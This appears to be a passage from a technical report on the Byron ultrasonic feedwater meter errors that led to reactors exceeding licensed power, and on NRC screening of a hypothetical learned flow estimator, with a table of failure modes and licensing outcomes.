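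The meter sends two ultrasonic beams across the pipe and times how long eddies in the water take to pass from one to the other. In an NRC email, *Leading Edge Flow Measurement (LEFM) OpE search info*, King (2006) attached bulletins in which Westinghouse, which sold the meter, explained how noise from nearby plant equipment could distort that time. If the measured time was too long, the flow read low. The noise could also make the flow read high, and it affected several, but not all, of the feedwater lines at the two stations.

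Exelon's *Licensed Maximum Power Level Exceeded Due to Inaccuracies in Feedwater Ultrasonic Flow* (2004) reports that Byron 1 reached 102.62 percent of its licensed power and Byron 2 reached 101.88 percent. The condition may have existed from May 2000 until August 2003.

There were warning signs. According to the bulletins that King attached, the correction factor should normally have changed by less than 0.3 percent between calibrations, but it changed by up to 1 percent. It also varied with reactor power, which it should not have. The NRC's *FOIA/PA-2008-0046* (2008), a list of documents released about the case, includes a January 2002 report titled "Unexplained Differences Between Byron & Braidwood". Byron kept using the meters for another 19 months. Exelon blamed a lack of questioning attitude and failure to use a diagnostic tool that could have identified the noise.

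Exelon found the error by comparing meters. In August 2003, the total from the four ultrasonic meters on Byron 1's separate feedwater lines differed by 1.572 percent from the reading from a fifth meter on the shared pipe, exceeding the acceptance limit of 0.70 percent. Exelon stopped using the corrections and at first assumed that the meter on the shared pipe was accurate. On that basis, it told the NRC that Byron 2 had exceeded its limit by about 0.6 percent.

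Exelon later measured the flow with a radioactive tracer and found that the meter on the shared pipe also read low and that the original venturis had been accurate. The estimate for Byron 2 tripled to 1.88 percent. Comparing two meters of the same type had revealed an error, but Exelon needed a method based on different physics to measure its size. A plant that checked one learned estimate against another could make the same mistake.

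Other plants had similar problems. NRC's *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment* attributes overpower at six plants to Crossflow. NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 12, 2003* records that River Bend in Louisiana may also have exceeded its power limit after installing a new ultrasonic meter.

In 2007 the NRC suspended its approval of Crossflow for new uses. Several of its reasons would apply to a learned estimator with little change. The supplier assumed that laboratory calibration would carry over to the plant, plants did not regularly recalibrate the meter in place against a traceable standard, and nobody had specified the flows and plant configurations for which the calibration was valid. A learned estimator not tested with a pump out of service would have the last of these weaknesses.

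Prior NRC approval might not have prevented the problem. The agency approved the supplier's technical report on Crossflow in March 2000. In January 2004, five months after Byron stopped using its meters, the agency approved a power increase at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska that relied on the same technology. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Westinghouse then warned the plant about possible inaccuracies, and the plant gave up the increase before using it.

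### Applying the comparison to version C

Version C screens in because the heat balance keeps the plant within its licensed power, supports the starting power assumed in the accident analyses, and provides the reference for calibrating the flux channels.

The different-result test may not stop it. Exelon had its safety analyses rechecked at 102.62 percent power plus 2 percent for measurement uncertainty, and every evaluated event still met its acceptance criteria. The NRC also considered the safety significance low, because small changes in power barely affect accident consequences and the analyses contain other margins. If the invented plant's revised analyses also met their limits, its engineers could reasonably conclude that a 2 percent error doesn't produce a different result.

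They still couldn't operate at 102 percent. The licence sets the power limit separately from the accident analyses, and Exelon had previously reported exceeding it by only 0.12 percent. Even with favourable accident results, a plant could not keep using a flow estimate that its operators knew was low.

The eighth question, about calculation methods, is another obstacle. The NRC allowed power recovery with Crossflow because a plant may switch to a method the agency has approved for the same purpose. Once the NRC suspended Crossflow's approval, plants could no longer use that argument for new changes. They also couldn't use it for a learned estimator that had no approval of its own.

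Version B's limiter would not solve the problem either. The plant gains output only when the estimate is lower than the venturi reading, and an error in that same direction causes overpower. A limiter that allows a 3 percent reduction to correct for fouling also allows the reactor to reach 103.1 percent if the venturi is clean. Using whichever flow is higher would be safe, but the plant would lose the extra output it paid for.

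Version C should therefore wait for an amendment supported by regular measurements of the true flow, made with a tracer or another method that doesn't depend on the estimator.

### Outcome of the review

The entries for version B assume no limiter. Those for version C cover only the heat balance.

| Version | Mode | Result | Already analysed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any of the six | Operator may misjudge flow during manual control | No comparison needed | Screens out while the other instruments stay in use |
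| B | Slightly low or high, or slow drift | Level settles a few points from its set value | Normal control covers it | Acceptable |
| B | Very high, or frozen high | Both valves close | Yes | Same result, but amendment needed for frequency |
| B | Very low, or frozen low | Both valves open fully | Yes, after revision (1.36 against a limit of 1.30) | Same result, but amendment needed for frequency |
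| B | Oscillating | Valves cycle and may fatigue metal | No | Amendment, or add a filter |
| B | Loops in disagreement | One steam generator overfills and the other loses feedwater | No | Amendment, or add a limiter |
| C | 2% low | Reactor runs at 102.04% power | Just outside the 102% assumption | Amendment |
| C | Drifting low | Power rises to 101.8% in 18 months | Only if other errors are small | Amendment, with regular flow measurements |
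| C | 2% high | Reactor runs at 98% power | Yes | Acceptable, with lost output |
| C | Frozen | Calculated power stops following real power | Yes, if operators notice from other instruments | Acceptable with an alarm |
| C | Oscillating | Average power is about right | Yes | Acceptable if the average is unbiased |
| C | Loops in disagreement | Equal and opposite errors cancel in the total | Yes, for power | Acceptable if the errors cancel |

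The power and level figures follow from the plant's assumed numbers. Several outcomes rest on judgement.

For version A, the team judged that operators will keep using the other instruments. Twelve successful crews are weak evidence for this, since they rule out only a failure rate above about 22 percent. The display would screen in if one crew followed a wrong estimate past the level limit, or if plant records showed that operators had stopped checking the venturi.

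For version B, the likelihood rating could change if tests in every pump arrangement produced no failures and the design disconnected the estimator outside those arrangements. The entry on disagreement depends on whether the NRC would accept a revised excess-feedwater analysis instead of a new one. The entry on oscillation would change if a simulation that included the valves showed swings too small to count towards fatigue.

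The frozen entry for version C assumes that operators would notice the flux channels and coolant temperatures rising while the calculated power did not change, which a simulator trial could test. The answer to the eighth question depends on how this plant's safety analysis report describes its power measurement. The size of the low error is the most important unknown. Tracer measurements at full power, before and after a refuelling and again late in the cycle, could show that the estimate stays within 0.5 percent of the true flow. That would give the NRC a reason to grant the amendment, but only for the trained version and plant conditions that the measurements covered.
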